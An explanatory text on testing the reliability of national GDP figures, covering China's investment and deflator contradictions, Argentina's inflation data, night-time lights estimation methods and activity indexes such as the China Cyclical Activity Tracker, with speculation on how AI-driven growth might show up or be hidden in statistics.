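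Growth that always lands on its target is a warning sign, much like growth that is too smooth. China's target was about 5 percent in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the first official results were 5.2, 5.0 and 5.0. If accurately reported growth missed its target with a standard deviation of one percentage point, it would come within 0.2 points about 16 percent of the time, and three years in a row about 0.4 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of half a point, the chance of three in a row would be 3 percent.

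A government that controls banks and large companies, however, can hit a growth target without lying, by ordering more building whenever growth falls short. Growth in lending should then pick up when private demand weakens. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) reports that in 2025 it instead sank to a record low of 6.3 percent, while growth in retail sales fell from 6.4 percent in May to 1.3 percent in November. Official GDP growth slipped only to 4.8 percent in the third quarter.

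China's reported growth isn't perfectly smooth either. The country reported only 3 percent growth in 2022, far below that year's target. BOFIT's *China's GDP growth slows in second quarter* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, notes that second-quarter growth of 4.3 percent missed the 2026 target range of 4.5 to 5 percent. Growth since the start of the year stayed within the range because first-quarter growth was 5 percent, and Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) puts it at 4.6 percent for the first nine months. The statistics bureau would not have published the second-quarter figure if it simply reported the target.

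### Components that contradict each other

The clearest recent contradiction is in China's official investment figures. The statistics bureau publishes a monthly tally of spending on projects, called fixed-asset investment, and separately reports how much investment (capital formation) contributed to GDP growth. According to Rhodium Group, the monthly tally for July to November 2025 was 11 percent lower than a year earlier. It was down 8 percent in the third quarter, yet the bureau reported that capital formation added 0.9 percentage points to growth that quarter.

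Investment is about 40 percent of China's GDP, so real investment had to grow by a little over 2 percent to add the official 0.9 points to growth. The monthly tally showed investment spending falling by 8 percent. Both figures can be right only if the prices of buildings and machines fell by about 10 percent in a year when prices in the economy as a whole fell by about 1 percent. If the tally was right and investment prices also fell by 1 percent, real investment shrank by 7 percent and took 2.8 points off growth. The official growth rate of 4.8 percent would then become about 1.1 percent, close to Rhodium's estimate for late 2025.

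The two measures are defined differently. Yicai's *Q2 GDP* (2026), by the economist Mark Kruger, points out that the monthly tally includes land purchases, which GDP excludes, and leaves out inventories, which GDP counts. Land sales have collapsed, and Chinese firms have been stockpiling imported goods, so Kruger thinks these differences probably account for most of the gap. Rhodium Group thinks they are too small to explain that much of it.

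The Economist's *China's weak investment numbers may reflect politics, not performance* agrees with Rhodium on definitions but considers a different explanation. Beijing has been campaigning against wasteful competition between provinces, and Andrew Batson of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics suspects that local governments now under-report their investment to look obedient. If he is right, the GDP figure may be accurate and the weak investment figures are false.

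The bureau has probably lowered its 2025 investment figures since it first published them. Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026) puts the total for January to October 2026 at 36.48 trillion yuan, which implies 39.7 trillion in the same months of 2025. But the bureau originally reported 37.2 trillion for the first nine months of 2025, which would leave 2.5 trillion for October, against an average of 4.1 trillion in each earlier month. October was probably not that bad. A downward revision is more likely, and it would mean that some of the investment first reported never happened. Since the 8.1 percent fall is measured from the lowered base, correcting past exaggeration can't explain it, although new under-reporting could.

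Even if the monthly tally is right, GDP may not be wrong by the same amount. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter* (2026), the bureau calculates quarterly GDP from the production side, using the output of farms, factories and service firms. Investment enters only when the bureau divides that total among uses. The total could be right even if the division is wrong, but consumption or net exports would then have to be higher than reported. Other countries' trade records limit how far net exports can be off, and weak retail sales make a large hidden rise in consumption hard to believe. The contradiction is therefore evidence against the headline figure, though weaker evidence than the raw numbers suggest.

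### An implausible deflator

An observer can work out the change in a government's deflator from the nominal and real growth it publishes. BOFIT's *Official figures on track to meet China's GDP target* (2025) gives nominal growth of 3.7 percent and real growth of 4.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025, so the deflator fell by about 1 percent (1.037/1.048 ≈ 0.99). The observer can then compare this change with prices collected by someone outside the government.

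Argentina's official inflation figures failed this comparison. In January 2007 the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites every day, and between late 2007 and early 2011 he found inflation of about 20 percent a year, while the official rate was 8 percent. Understating inflation saved the government money, because payments on many of its bonds rose with the official rate. The government also fined private economists who published higher estimates. In 2013 the IMF censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP data.

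The Argentine government also had a reason to report low growth. It had promised some bondholders extra payments in any year when growth passed a set rate, about 3.2 percent for 2013. After changing the base year of its national accounts, it announced growth of 3.0 percent. In 2023 a London court ruled against it and awarded the bondholders about 1.3 billion euros. An analyst who assumed that Argentina always overstated growth would have misjudged 2013.

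A deflator can also be wrong when nobody is trying to distort it. Many statistical offices adjust a firm's value added for changes in the price of what it sells but ignore the price of what it buys. Suppose a factory sells goods for 100 and spends 60 on materials, so its value added is 40. The next year it makes the same goods from the same materials, but material prices fall by 10 percent and the price of its goods falls by 5 percent. Value added becomes 95 − 54 = 41, and dividing by 0.95 gives 43.2. The office reports 8 percent growth, although the factory's real output has not changed. IMF staff criticized this method in India's national accounts, which they rated C in November 2025.

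Rhodium Group argues that no economy has ever grown by 5 percent a year through years of deflation, as China claims to have done for ten quarters. That is suggestive, but the history is less clear-cut, since by common estimates American output grew rapidly while prices fell in the 1870s. Prices can fall because demand is weak or because machines improve. If AI made many goods much cheaper to produce, the economy would grow fast while prices fell, and anyone applying Rhodium's rule would reject a true figure.

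Measured growth in chip exports depends heavily on how much of a rise in value statisticians attribute to inflation and how much to better chips. BOFIT reports that the value of China's microchip exports in June 2026 was 120 percent higher than a year earlier, while the volume rose by only 5.1 percent. Statisticians would record growth of 5 percent if they treated the whole difference as inflation, and 120 percent if they treated it as better chips. According to Yicai, chip exports rose by $55 billion in the second quarter, about 1 percent of China's quarterly GDP, and chip imports rose by $67 billion. Errors in the two would partly cancel, but each increase is as large as the moderate rise in growth that an observer is trying to detect.

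### Local figures that do not add up

Regional output should sum to national output. For years China's did not, and *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used the gap to study falsification. Local governments collected the data and benefited from reporting high numbers. The national statistics bureau then adjusted GDP, by about 5 percent on average since the mid-2000s. Industry accounted for the whole gap on the production side, and investment accounted for it on the spending side.

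Chen and colleagues then re-estimated the output of industrial, wholesale and retail firms from value-added tax records, since companies rarely pay tax on sales they did not make. They found that local exaggeration grew after 2008 while the bureau's correction did not. They estimate that true growth between 2008 and 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year below the official rate, which would make official GDP in 2016 about 13 percent too high. Their revised version, which also covers construction, has a difference of 1.8 points a year for 2010 to 2016. Tax data can also be falsified, as Nanning's circular land payments show, but faking receipts requires real money and leaves bank records.

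Comparing local and national GDP figures no longer works well as a test for China. Wang and colleagues explain that local and national offices calculated GDP separately until 2020. The national bureau now controls both calculations, so agreement between the figures is no longer independent confirmation.

### Digit tests and missing series

In many natural collections of numbers, about 30 percent start with 1 and under 5 percent start with 9. This pattern follows Benford's law, which gives the expected share of each leading digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). People who invent numbers tend to spread the digits too evenly. Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011) found in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* that Greece's figures departed further from the law than those of any other euro country. Greece had already admitted to understating its deficits, so the test confirmed a known case.

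Benford's law is a weak test of growth figures. In a set of 100 genuine figures, chance alone can put the share that start with 1 anywhere from about 21 to 39 percent. Growth rates themselves are unsuitable because they cluster in a narrow range. The test also misses an official who raises every figure by 5 percent or uses a false deflator, because multiplying numbers that follow Benford's law by a constant gives numbers that also follow it. Passing a digit test is therefore almost no evidence that figures have not been manipulated, though failing one is a reason to look more closely.

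Series that governments stop publishing are often more informative. China suspended its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after it had reached a record 21.3 percent, and brought it back five months later with a definition that excluded students and gave a much lower number. The timing suggests that the figure embarrassed officials. Russia had a different motive, because the data it withheld would have helped other countries aim their sanctions. Its customs service stopped publishing detailed trade figures in April 2022, and the government withheld oil output as well in 2023. Russia still publishes GDP, but outsiders can no longer check the export component against Russian records, and the GDP deflator is already in doubt.

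An observer should therefore keep a dated list of the series a country publishes, and note whether each was rising or falling when it stopped. A country that drops a falling series is probably hiding a weakness, but if the series was rising fast, as chip output or electricity sold to data centers might be, the country might be hiding a strength.

### From the tests to a grade

| Grade | When it applies | How to use the official growth rate | Example |
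|---|---|---|---|
| A | The office can refuse pressure, and no serious test fails | Accept it, within about half a point | United States, with its independence under watch |
| B | Tests fail in ways that poor data collection explains | Allow one or two points either way | India, on the IMF's 2025 rating |
| C | There is a known motive, and several failures point the same way | Treat it as a limit, with the truth up to three points beyond | China |
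| D | Essential series are missing, or outside evidence refutes the figure | Set it aside and estimate growth from outside | Russia since 2022, Argentina from 2007 |

The margins are rough judgments, and an observer should adjust them to the country. Failures count separately only if they have separate causes. For example, a false price index will make both the Engel curve test and the deflator test fail, and the two failures should count as one.

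China's C is debatable. It has a capable statistical office but strong motives to overstate growth. It fails the tests on punctual growth, investment and, for years up to 2016, the tax comparison, all in the direction of overstatement. But the investment contradiction has another possible explanation, and outside estimates for 2025 range from about half the official rate to no overstatement at all. Yicai's *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* (2025) is the most favourable to the official figures, because an estimate built mainly on other countries' trade records gave slightly faster growth. It adds that policymakers need to know how the economy is performing, but this argument is weaker if, as Rhodium believes, officials already know that the published data are not credible. For countries where nobody has run these tests, the political system is a starting point for judging the figures,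 because the economist Luis Martínez found, using night-time lights, that autocracies tend to overstate growth.

### Would a government overstate its AI gains or hide them?

Chinese officials currently advertise AI. When total investment fell by 5.7 percent in the first half of 2026, the statistics bureau's deputy head singled out AI among the areas where spending was growing robustly, according to Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 5.7 pct in first six months* (2026). In October the bureau attributed more than 40 percent of growth to "new growth drivers," a category too broad to isolate AI's share. Rhodium Group observes that Beijing now seldom compares its GDP growth with America's and instead points to its technology, including DeepSeek's AI models. These sources do not show that China inflates AI's contribution.

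This paragraph is inference, since no government has yet faced the choice on a large scale. Overstating the figures would be easy, and much of it would happen without orders from the top. Once Beijing rewards AI investment, a local official can relabel an ordinary office park as a computing center, much as Jiuquan relabeled its landscaping. Reported AI spending would then rise without a matching rise in chip imports or electricity use.

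A government has more reason to hide military systems and computing capacity than GDP. It might fear that visible success would bring tighter export controls, or it might have signed an agreement that limits AI. It would then probably withhold selected series, as Russia did, because it is hard to fake a slow economy consistently across hundreds of series. The warning signs would be the reverse of those for overstatement, with chips and power use rising while the official AI figures stayed flat or disappeared.

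Smoothing could conceal an acceleration even if nobody meant to hide AI's effects. Officials with a 5 percent growth target gain little from reporting 7 percent, and a real boom would let them correct past exaggerations without announcing it. Rhodium Group estimates that China's true GDP in 2025 was about 11 percent below the official level. If AI raised true growth to 7 percent while the statistics bureau kept reporting 5 percent, that gap would close in about six years with no change in the published growth rate.

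## Estimating growth from night-time lights

Satellite records of night-time lights provide an estimate of growth that does not come from a country's government, and they cover nearly every inhabited place on Earth. People light more streets, shops, homes and building sites as they get richer. But the light that reaches a satellite also depends on the kind of lamp, the weather and the age of the sensor. Economists therefore treat lights as a second, noisy measure of growth and work out how much weight to give it relative to the official figure.

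### What the satellites record

The longest record comes from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), a series of US Air Force weather satellites whose digital archive starts in 1992. Their sensors were designed to detect clouds by moonlight, but they also record city lights. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) explain in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* how the images become annual data. Government scientists discard nights with a bright moon, cloud, auroras or forest fires and average the rest, about 39 nights a year for a typical place. Each square of land, a little under one kilometer across at the equator, gets a number from 0 for darkness to 63 for the brightest light.

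Because the scale stops at 63, the center of a rich city cannot register as getting any brighter. This "top-coding" affects only 0.1 percent of squares worldwide, but 1.6 percent in the Netherlands. A worse problem is that the sensor's gain, or amplification of incoming light, varies and nobody recorded the settings, so a town with the same lamps could score 40 one year and 45 the next. The satellites also drift in their orbits. One passed over at about 8 pm local time in 2012 and at about 5 pm in 2019 (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024, *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*).

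Since 2012, newer satellites have carried the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), a sensor that resolves detail about 45 times finer than DMSP and can measure both dim villages and bright city centers. NASA's Black Marble product, made from VIIRS data, uses three times as many nights a year as the DMSP averages and separates snowy nights, when the ground reflects more light, from the rest. AI had little effect on any economy before the 2020s, so VIIRS covers the whole period of interest and provides about a decade of earlier data for comparison.

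VIIRS passes overhead at about 1:30 am, when most shops and restaurants have closed, so it mainly records lamps that stay on all night. Weak lamps do not register. In one DMSP experiment, researchers lit dark wilderness with a bank of 1,000-watt lamps, using reflectors to throw the light upward, and the satellites detected the light on only half of the nights.

Night-time lights follow large economic changes. Between 1992 and 2008 South Korea's GDP rose by 119 percent and its average brightness by 72 percent, while North Korea's brightness fell by 7 percent. The town of Ilakaka in Madagascar was dark in the DMSP satellite data until prospectors found sapphires nearby in 1998, and over the next five years its lights spread and brightened. Lights react less to recessions. Indonesia's economy shrank by 13 percent in the Asian financial crisis of 1998, but its lights dimmed by only 6 percent.

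### Weighing lights against the official figure

Henderson and colleagues start from two equations. Let y be a country's true growth, z its official growth and x the growth of its measured light:

z = y + e₁

x = β·y + e₂

Here e₁ is the error in the official figure, and e₂ is the part of the change in satellite-recorded light that growth does not cause. The structural elasticity, β, is the percentage by which light increases when output increases by 1 percent. The method depends on e₁ and e₂ being unrelated, which is plausible because errors in official figures should have nothing to do with clouds or aging sensors.

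An observer has to work backwards, from light to growth. Regressing official growth on lights growth across many countries gives the predictive elasticity, ψ:

ψ = cov(x, z) / var(x) = (1/β) × β²σ_y² / (β²σ_y² + σ₂²)

σ_y² is the variance of true growth across countries and σ₂² is the variance of e₂. Errors in the official figures make ψ less precise but do not bias it, because they are unrelated to light. Poor GDP data are therefore good enough to estimate ψ, and the observer can then predict each country's growth from its lights alone.

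The last step combines the two estimates:

best estimate = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × lights-based growth

If V₁ is the variance of the error in official growth and V₂ that of the error in lights-based growth, the combined error has variance λ²V₁ + (1 − λ)²V₂. This is smallest when

λ = V₂ / (V₁ + V₂), where V₂ = σ_y²σ₂² / (β²σ_y² + σ₂²)

The data alone cannot determine all of these quantities, so Henderson and colleagues assume that in low- and middle-income countries with decent statistics, 90 percent of the variation in official growth reflects true growth. They then calculate how much larger the official error must be in 30 countries with very weak statistical offices. For growth between 1992–93 and 2005–06, V₁ in those 30 countries is 0.037 and V₂ is 0.035, so official growth gets a weight (λ) of 0.48 and lights get 0.52. In the countries with better data, official growth gets a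 weight of 0.85.

These variances describe total growth over 13 years. For average annual growth, the official figure for a weak-data country is typically wrong by about 1.5 percentage points, the lights-based figure by 1.4, and the combined figure by 1.0. Adding lights removes about a third of the error, but the remaining error is as large as the moderate rise in growth.

If a country with a weak statistical office reports 5 percent growth a year and its lights predict 2 percent, the best estimate is 0.48 × 5 + 0.52 × 2, or 3.4 percent. For a country with better statistics, the same two figures would give 4.6 percent. These estimates assume that 90 percent of the variation in official growth in the better-data countries is real. The estimate for the weak-data country would be 3.7 percent if all of that variation were real, and 2.8 percent if only 60 percent were.

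Myanmar had the largest correction in the sample. Its military government reported growth of 10.0 percent a year, the country's lights predicted 3.3 percent, and the combined estimate is 6.5 percent. Burundi, which went through a civil war, reported that its economy shrank by 0.7 percent a year. Its lights predicted growth of 2.9 percent, and the combined estimate is 1.1 percent growth.

### Why the two elasticities differ

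The estimated structural elasticity is 1.15, so an economy that grows by 10 percent emits roughly 11 or 12 percent more light. The predictive elasticity is only about 0.3, so 10 percent more light raises the growth estimate by 3 percent, not the almost 9 percent that inverting the structural elasticity would give.

The reason is that differences in true growth account for only about 36 percent of the variation in lights growth between countries, and the rest is noise from sensors, lamps and the mix of industries. When a country's lights brighten unusually fast, some of the brightening is probably noise, so the best estimate of its economic growth rises by only part of what the brightening implies. Multiplying 1/1.15 by 0.36 gives 0.31, close to the 0.33 that Henderson and colleagues estimate directly for low- and middle-income countries.

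Unusual growth therefore looks more ordinary in a lights-based estimate than it is. In their sample the prediction is roughly

lights-based growth = 2.8 + 0.33 × lights growth (percent a year)

The 2.8 reflects average growth among these countries and any difference between the satellites of the early 1990s and those of 2006. A country whose lights did not change still gets a prediction of 2.8 percent. In the worked example, a prediction of 2 percent means the country's lights were dimming by about 2.5 percent a year.

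This caution makes sense when correcting the records of 30 ordinary countries, but it makes a break with the past harder to detect. If a country's true growth rises by three points and its light rises in the usual proportion, lights growth increases by about 3.5 points, but the lights-based estimate of GDP growth increases by only 1.1. A better test for an acceleration is to use the structural elasticity to calculate how much light each hypothesis implies, and compare that with the images.

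*The Value of Luminosity Data as a Proxy for Economic Statistics*, by Chen and Nordhaus, uses a similar method but gives lights less weight. (Nordhaus also proposed the tests for an economic singularity.) It concludes that lights add very little where statistics are good, but may help for the worst-documented countries, especially after wars. It also finds lights more useful for estimating the level of output than its growth, which limits their use for detecting an acceleration. According to NSF, the American science-funding agency, Nordhaus considered the quality of the DMSP data the main constraint. VIIRS data have since eased that constraint.

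Henderson and colleagues think lights suit long-run growth best. But the IMF paper *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Beyer, Hu and Yao, 2022) extends the approach to quarterly activity, allowing the errors in lights to be larger in some countries than in others. Quarterly estimates would give an earlier warning, but there would be less time for the noise to average out.

### Using lights to detect overstatement

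The weighted average assumes that errors in official growth figures are unintentional and as likely to be too low as too high. If a government adds two percentage points to its reported growth every year, the average still includes nearly one of those points. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses night-time lights to look for this kind of bias.

Suppose that all governments report honestly except autocrats, who multiply their growth by some factor. They cannot multiply their lights, so a given rise in light will go with a larger rise in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez tests for this with the regression

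ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + φ₀·ln(lights) + φ₁·A + φ₂·A² + φ₃·A·ln(lights)

A is a country's score on Freedom House's index of political freedom, rescaled to run from 0 (freest) to 6 (least free). The country effects absorb lasting differences between countries, such as how brightly a society lights its streets, and the year effects absorb changes common to all countries, such as a new satellite. The ratio φ₃/φ₀ estimates how much each step up the scale inflates reported growth. The test does not detect a government that adds the same amount to growth every year instead of multiplying it, because this does not affect the ratio.

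An early version of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018) reported a φ₀ of 0.238 and a φ₃ of 0.012. Each step toward repression thus inflates reported growth by about 5 percent, and the six steps to the most repressive regimes inflate it by about 30 percent. The published paper extends the data to 184 countries and the years 1992 to 2013, and puts the overstatement at about 35 percent. At that rate, an autocracy with true growth of 2 percent reports 2.7 percent, as a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute illustrates.

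All of this assumes that, without manipulation, light and GDP would be related in the same way under every regime. Most of the checks in the early version support this assumption. The gap between regimes was larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election, when leaders had most to gain from a good figure. Among poor countries, it appeared only once their income was too high to qualify for cheap World Bank loans, which removed the incentive to look poor. It showed up in government spending and investment, which outsiders find hard to check, but not in exports or imports, which trading partners also record. A real difference in how autocracies use light would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

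A stricter test lets the relationship between light and GDP differ by country, so that the estimate relies only on changes of regime within countries. In the early version, this test reduced the estimated exaggeration by the most repressive regimes from 39 to 22 percent, and the evidence for it became weak (p = 0.085). *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019) also allows country-specific relationships and estimates markedly less manipulation than earlier work. It finds signs of manipulation in democracies too. Where reported growth exceeded lights-based growth by 1 percent, the share of people intending to vote for the government later rose by about half a percentage point.

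Income differences between regimes are another reason for caution. Henderson and colleagues found hints that a given rise in light goes with a smaller rise in GDP in rich countries than elsewhere, although their estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Most rich countries are democracies, so an effect of income alone could look like autocratic exaggeration. Martinez found that differences in development did not explain the result, and income would not easily explain the timing around elections and aid thresholds. Autocracies probably do overstate growth on average, but by less than 35 percent.

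An average factor such as 1.35 cannot correct a single country's figure. Dividing a reported 5 percent by 1.35 gives 3.7 percent, and that 1.3-point correction is no larger than the typical error of a lights-based estimate. Some autocrats report honestly, and others underreport growth when it benefits them. The correction would also understate real rapid growth, since an autocracy that honestly reported 20 percent would be adjusted down to 14.8 percent.

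### China, understated or overstated

Lights-based studies of China disagree about whether official figures overstate growth. Official figures implied that the economy more than tripled between 1992 and 2008. In an early version of his paper, Martinez applied the average correction and found that it grew to about two and a half times its starting size. Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of cities is covered in the discussion of local officials, also found overstatement. But Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, found that growth at the end of 2015 was slightly above the official rate, at a time when the financial press expected a "hard landing".

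Clark and colleagues use lights to decide which other indicators deserve trust, rather than converting lights into growth. For 2004 to 2013 they regress the lights of Chinese provinces on indicators such as bank loans, electricity production and rail freight. If the errors in lights are unrelated to the errors in the indicators, an indicator's coefficient is proportional to the weight it should have in the best estimate of true growth. Bank loans received well over half of the total weight and rail freight much less than a third. In 2015 freight and electricity fell while lending kept growing fast, so the weighted index showed no collapse.

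This is a clever way to avoid choosing weights by hand, but it has two limitations for China. The weights are only relative, so Clark and colleagues set the scale by fitting their index to official GDP growth up to 2012. If the government had overstated growth by two points in each of those years, the index would overstate it by two points too. The method can therefore show whether growth slowed more than the government admitted, but not whether the earlier figures were true. The index also relies heavily on bank lending, which the government can order banks to increase when the economy weakens. Loans that only keep failing firms alive would count as growth.

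So the two results for China do not directly contradict each other, because growth could have been exaggerated for years before 2012 and still not have collapsed in 2015. Treating either paper's title as a judgment on today's Chinese figures would go well beyond the evidence.

### Lamps, farms and the size of the map

In the United States, measured night-time light has been falling while real GDP has grown by about 2 percent a year. Gibson and colleagues find this decline in both DMSP and VIIRS data, inside and outside cities. They suggest growing concern about light pollution and the switch from older lamps to LEDs as possible causes. White LEDs emit a good deal of blue light, which VIIRS hardly registers, so a street can look dimmer from orbit after its lamps are replaced with LEDs, even if it looks brighter to people on the ground.

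Replacing street lamps could easily hide an acceleration in growth. If a country replaces its lamps over five years and measured light falls by 20 percent as a result, or 4.4 percent a year, then at a predictive elasticity of 0.33 the lights-based growth estimate would be about 1.5 percentage points a year lower. Year effects remove the part of the change that all countries share, but an observer still has to check whether this country replaced its lamps sooner or faster than others.

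Satellites detect almost no light from farming. The elasticity of farm output with respect to light is about a tenth of that for urban activity, and more than 99 percent of the DMSP squares in Madagascar and Mozambique are dark. Oil production, by contrast, can emit a lot of light where few people live. Zones where companies burn off unwanted gas emit about 31 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's measured light but contain 1.5 percent of its people. Henderson and colleagues exclude Equatorial Guinea because nearly all of its light comes from gas flares.

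Night-time lights show growth mainly when dark places become lit. Gibson and colleagues separated the lit area of American counties from its brightness and found that the elasticity for lit area was nine times that for brightness. Lights data therefore pick up new suburbs and industrial parks but miss a busier office in an old building.

Even with the same satellites and years, the elasticity depends on the country and on the size of the areas compared. Gibson and colleagues estimated it from changes between 2012 and 2019, using a standard VIIRS product:

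| Country | Small areas (counties or districts) | Large areas (provinces or states) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Indonesia | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| United States | 0.18 | 0.07 |

If lights in one part of China grow seven points a year faster than the national average, the county-level elasticity of GDP with respect to lights implies that its GDP is growing 1.3 points faster than average, while the province-level elasticity implies 4.6 points. An observer can't use an elasticity from abroad either, since the estimate for American states is too small to distinguish from zero.

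Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026), in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, explain part of this variation mathematically. They consider regressions that compare places of a given size. Let μ be the elasticity of output with respect to light in the smallest locations. The regression gives approximately

μ − μκ + (1 − μ) × (δ − μρ/2)

The term μκ is attenuation caused by noise, where κ is the share of noise in the signal. The same effect lowers the predictive elasticity in Henderson's method. The last term is aggregation bias, where δ measures how much of the difference in total light between areas comes from differences in their size, and ρ measures how the unevenness of light within an area changes with its total light.

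In small areas, noise dominates. With μ at 0.6, κ at 0.3 and negligible aggregation, the regression gives 0.42. In large areas, the noise averages out while the aggregation term grows. With κ at 0.05, δ at 0.6 and ρ at zero, the same economy gives 0.81. The estimate changes with the size of the areas, even though people use light in the same way. Aggregation pulls the estimate towards 1, so it has no effect when the elasticity is already 1.

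Fiaschi and colleagues tested this with Black Marble data for 2012 to 2019. The elasticity was close to 1 in Italy and the United States, roughly 1 in Brazil, and well below 1 in Indonesia and Kenya. In Indonesia it moved towards 1 when they combined districts into provinces, as the formula predicts. The American result is compatible with Gibson's 0.18 because Gibson and colleagues measure changes within a place over time, which are much harder to detect than differences between places. Several studies of the United States and China put the elasticity near 1 for differences between places and below 0.1 for changes over time. American lights therefore show fairly well where output is, but they provide very little information about whether it is speeding up.

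Better processing helps in some of these cases. *Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) builds a continuous series for 1992 to 2023. It estimates the true brightness of top-coded squares, removes light that spills over from neighboring squares, and converts VIIRS data into DMSP-like values using a machine-learning model trained on 2013, when both sensors were working. The adjusted series predicts local schooling, wealth and electrification better than the raw one, especially over time and in small areas. The improvement is minor for large regions, so it probably adds little to estimates of national growth.

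The conversion also loses the advantages of VIIRS. For studying AI's effect on growth, it is probably wiser to use Black Marble alone from 2012 and keep the merged series for countries where a longer history matters.

### What lights could reveal about AI

AI-driven growth would show up in night-time lights to the extent that it involves construction. If robots and AI-run firms built factories, mines, roads and housing on dark land, the lit area would spread, as it did around Ilakaka and across South Korea. If a low- or middle-income country grew by 20 percent a year in this way, a structural elasticity of 1.15 implies that its lights would grow by about 23 percent a year. After three years it would be about 64 percent brighter than if it had grown by 4 percent a year. New lamps or an ordinary building boom would not easily explain such a difference.

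Night-time lights cannot reliably reveal a moderate rise in growth. One extra percentage point of growth a year would make a country about 15 percent brighter after 13 years than it would otherwise be. Over that period, the noise in Henderson's data can make a typical country's lights 30 percent dimmer or 43 percent brighter than its growth implies. VIIRS reduces the noise from the sensor, but not the noise from the mix of industries.

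AI causes the most trouble for this method by changing the mix of goods and services an economy produces. Henderson and colleagues noted that steel and software both add to GDP but that steel adds more light. They treated the difference as noise, which was reasonable when it varied haphazardly between countries. AI would turn it into a consistent bias, because software, research, legal work, design and customer service can all expand without adding much light. Data centers also emit little light for their size, since their electricity goes into chips and cooling, so satellite images of the buildings and equipment are far more informative than their night-time light. Even factories could become dimmer, because robots can work in the dark.

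In the earlier example, the country's true growth rises from 4 to 7 percent. If two of the three extra points come from AI services that emit no light, the remaining point raises lights growth by 1.15 points and the lights-based estimate of GDP growth by only 0.4 points. This increase is well within the usual error, so an observer would miss the largest acceleration in the country's recent history.

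The same bias undermines Martinez's test. If an autocracy accurately reports fast growth from AI services, its GDP will rise much more than its lights, which looks the same as exaggeration in the regression. The more AI growth there is in autocracies, the more dishonest they will appear. It would be better to compare lights with the reported growth of light-emitting industries, such as manufacturing and construction, and to test the growth of services by other means.

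| Official growth | Lights | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | Speed up | Physical expansion, with or without AI | Whether robots and AI are behind the building |
| Speeds up | Unchanged | Service-led growth, exaggeration or a switch to LEDs | Sales and use of AI services |
| Unchanged | Speed up | Hidden expansion, or new lighting without new output | Freight, metals and power use |
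| Unchanged | Unchanged | No acceleration, or one in services that the accounts miss | Computing capacity and AI use |

Flat night-time lights are strong evidence against a rapid, prolonged expansion of factories and cities, provided the country has not recently replaced its lamps. They do not imply zero growth, because in Henderson's sample the predicted growth for a country with unchanged lights was 2.8 percent a year. They also provide almost no evidence about growth in AI services. Suppose an observer initially gives acceleration a 20 percent chance, split equally between physical expansion and services. If flat lights rule out physical expansion and are equally likely with a services acceleration or no acceleration, the chance of acceleration falls to 10/90, or 11 percent, all of it for services.

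## Building an activity index from other data

Satellite data give only a weak sign of economic activity in offices and on farms. Power companies, railways, shops and banks record many other signs of activity every month. An activity index combines such records into a single series, so observers can track the economy without relying on GDP. Economists have built most of these indexes for China, so most of the evidence on how well they work also comes from China.

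### Li Keqiang's three numbers

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party's chief in the province of Liaoning and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that provincial GDP figures were "man-made". Li looked instead at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. After the conversation leaked, The Economist built an index from the three series, and banks made their own versions. A common one is

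index growth = 0.40 × electricity growth + 0.35 × loan growth + 0.25 × rail freight growth

The weights suited a province of steel mills and coal mines. Services now produce more than half of China's GDP, and they need little freight or electricity. Suppose industry and services each make up half of an economy, and both grow by 8 percent. Industry then slows to 2 percent, while services and lending keep growing at 8. GDP growth falls to 5 percent, but electricity and freight growth fall to 2 percent with industry, so the index falls to 4.1 and exaggerates the slowdown. Something similar happened in China in 2015, when freight and electricity use fell while lending kept growing. AI could cause the opposite error, because data centers raise electricity use even if their output is worth little.

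Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015), in *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, tested many combinations of indicators against Chinese data for 2000 to 2014. The best one kept electricity and rail freight, dropped bank loans, and added retail sales and an index of raw materials supply. By the 2019 version, the preferred set had grown to eight indicators. The best indicators change as the economy does, so any fixed set needs rechecking every few years.

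### From many series to one

The San Francisco Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, now maintains the eight-indicator index as the China Cyclical Activity Tracker, or China CAT. The indicators, listed in *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, are consumer sentiment, electricity production, exports, fixed-asset investment, new floor space, industrial production, rail freight and retail sales. The bank combines them into one number in four steps.

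The bank first computes each indicator's growth over four quarters, which removes seasonal swings. It then subtracts each indicator's own slow-moving trend, because the series have different trends and the index would otherwise mix them with the ups and downs. Next it divides each result by its standard deviation, so that a volatile series such as new floor space does not drown out a steady one such as retail sales. For indicator i in quarter t this gives

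z(i,t) = (growth(i,t) − trend(i,t)) / standard deviation(i)

The last step, called principal components, finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the z values vary as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Series that move together get large weights because their movements reinforce each other in the sum, and a series that moves independently of the others gets a small one.

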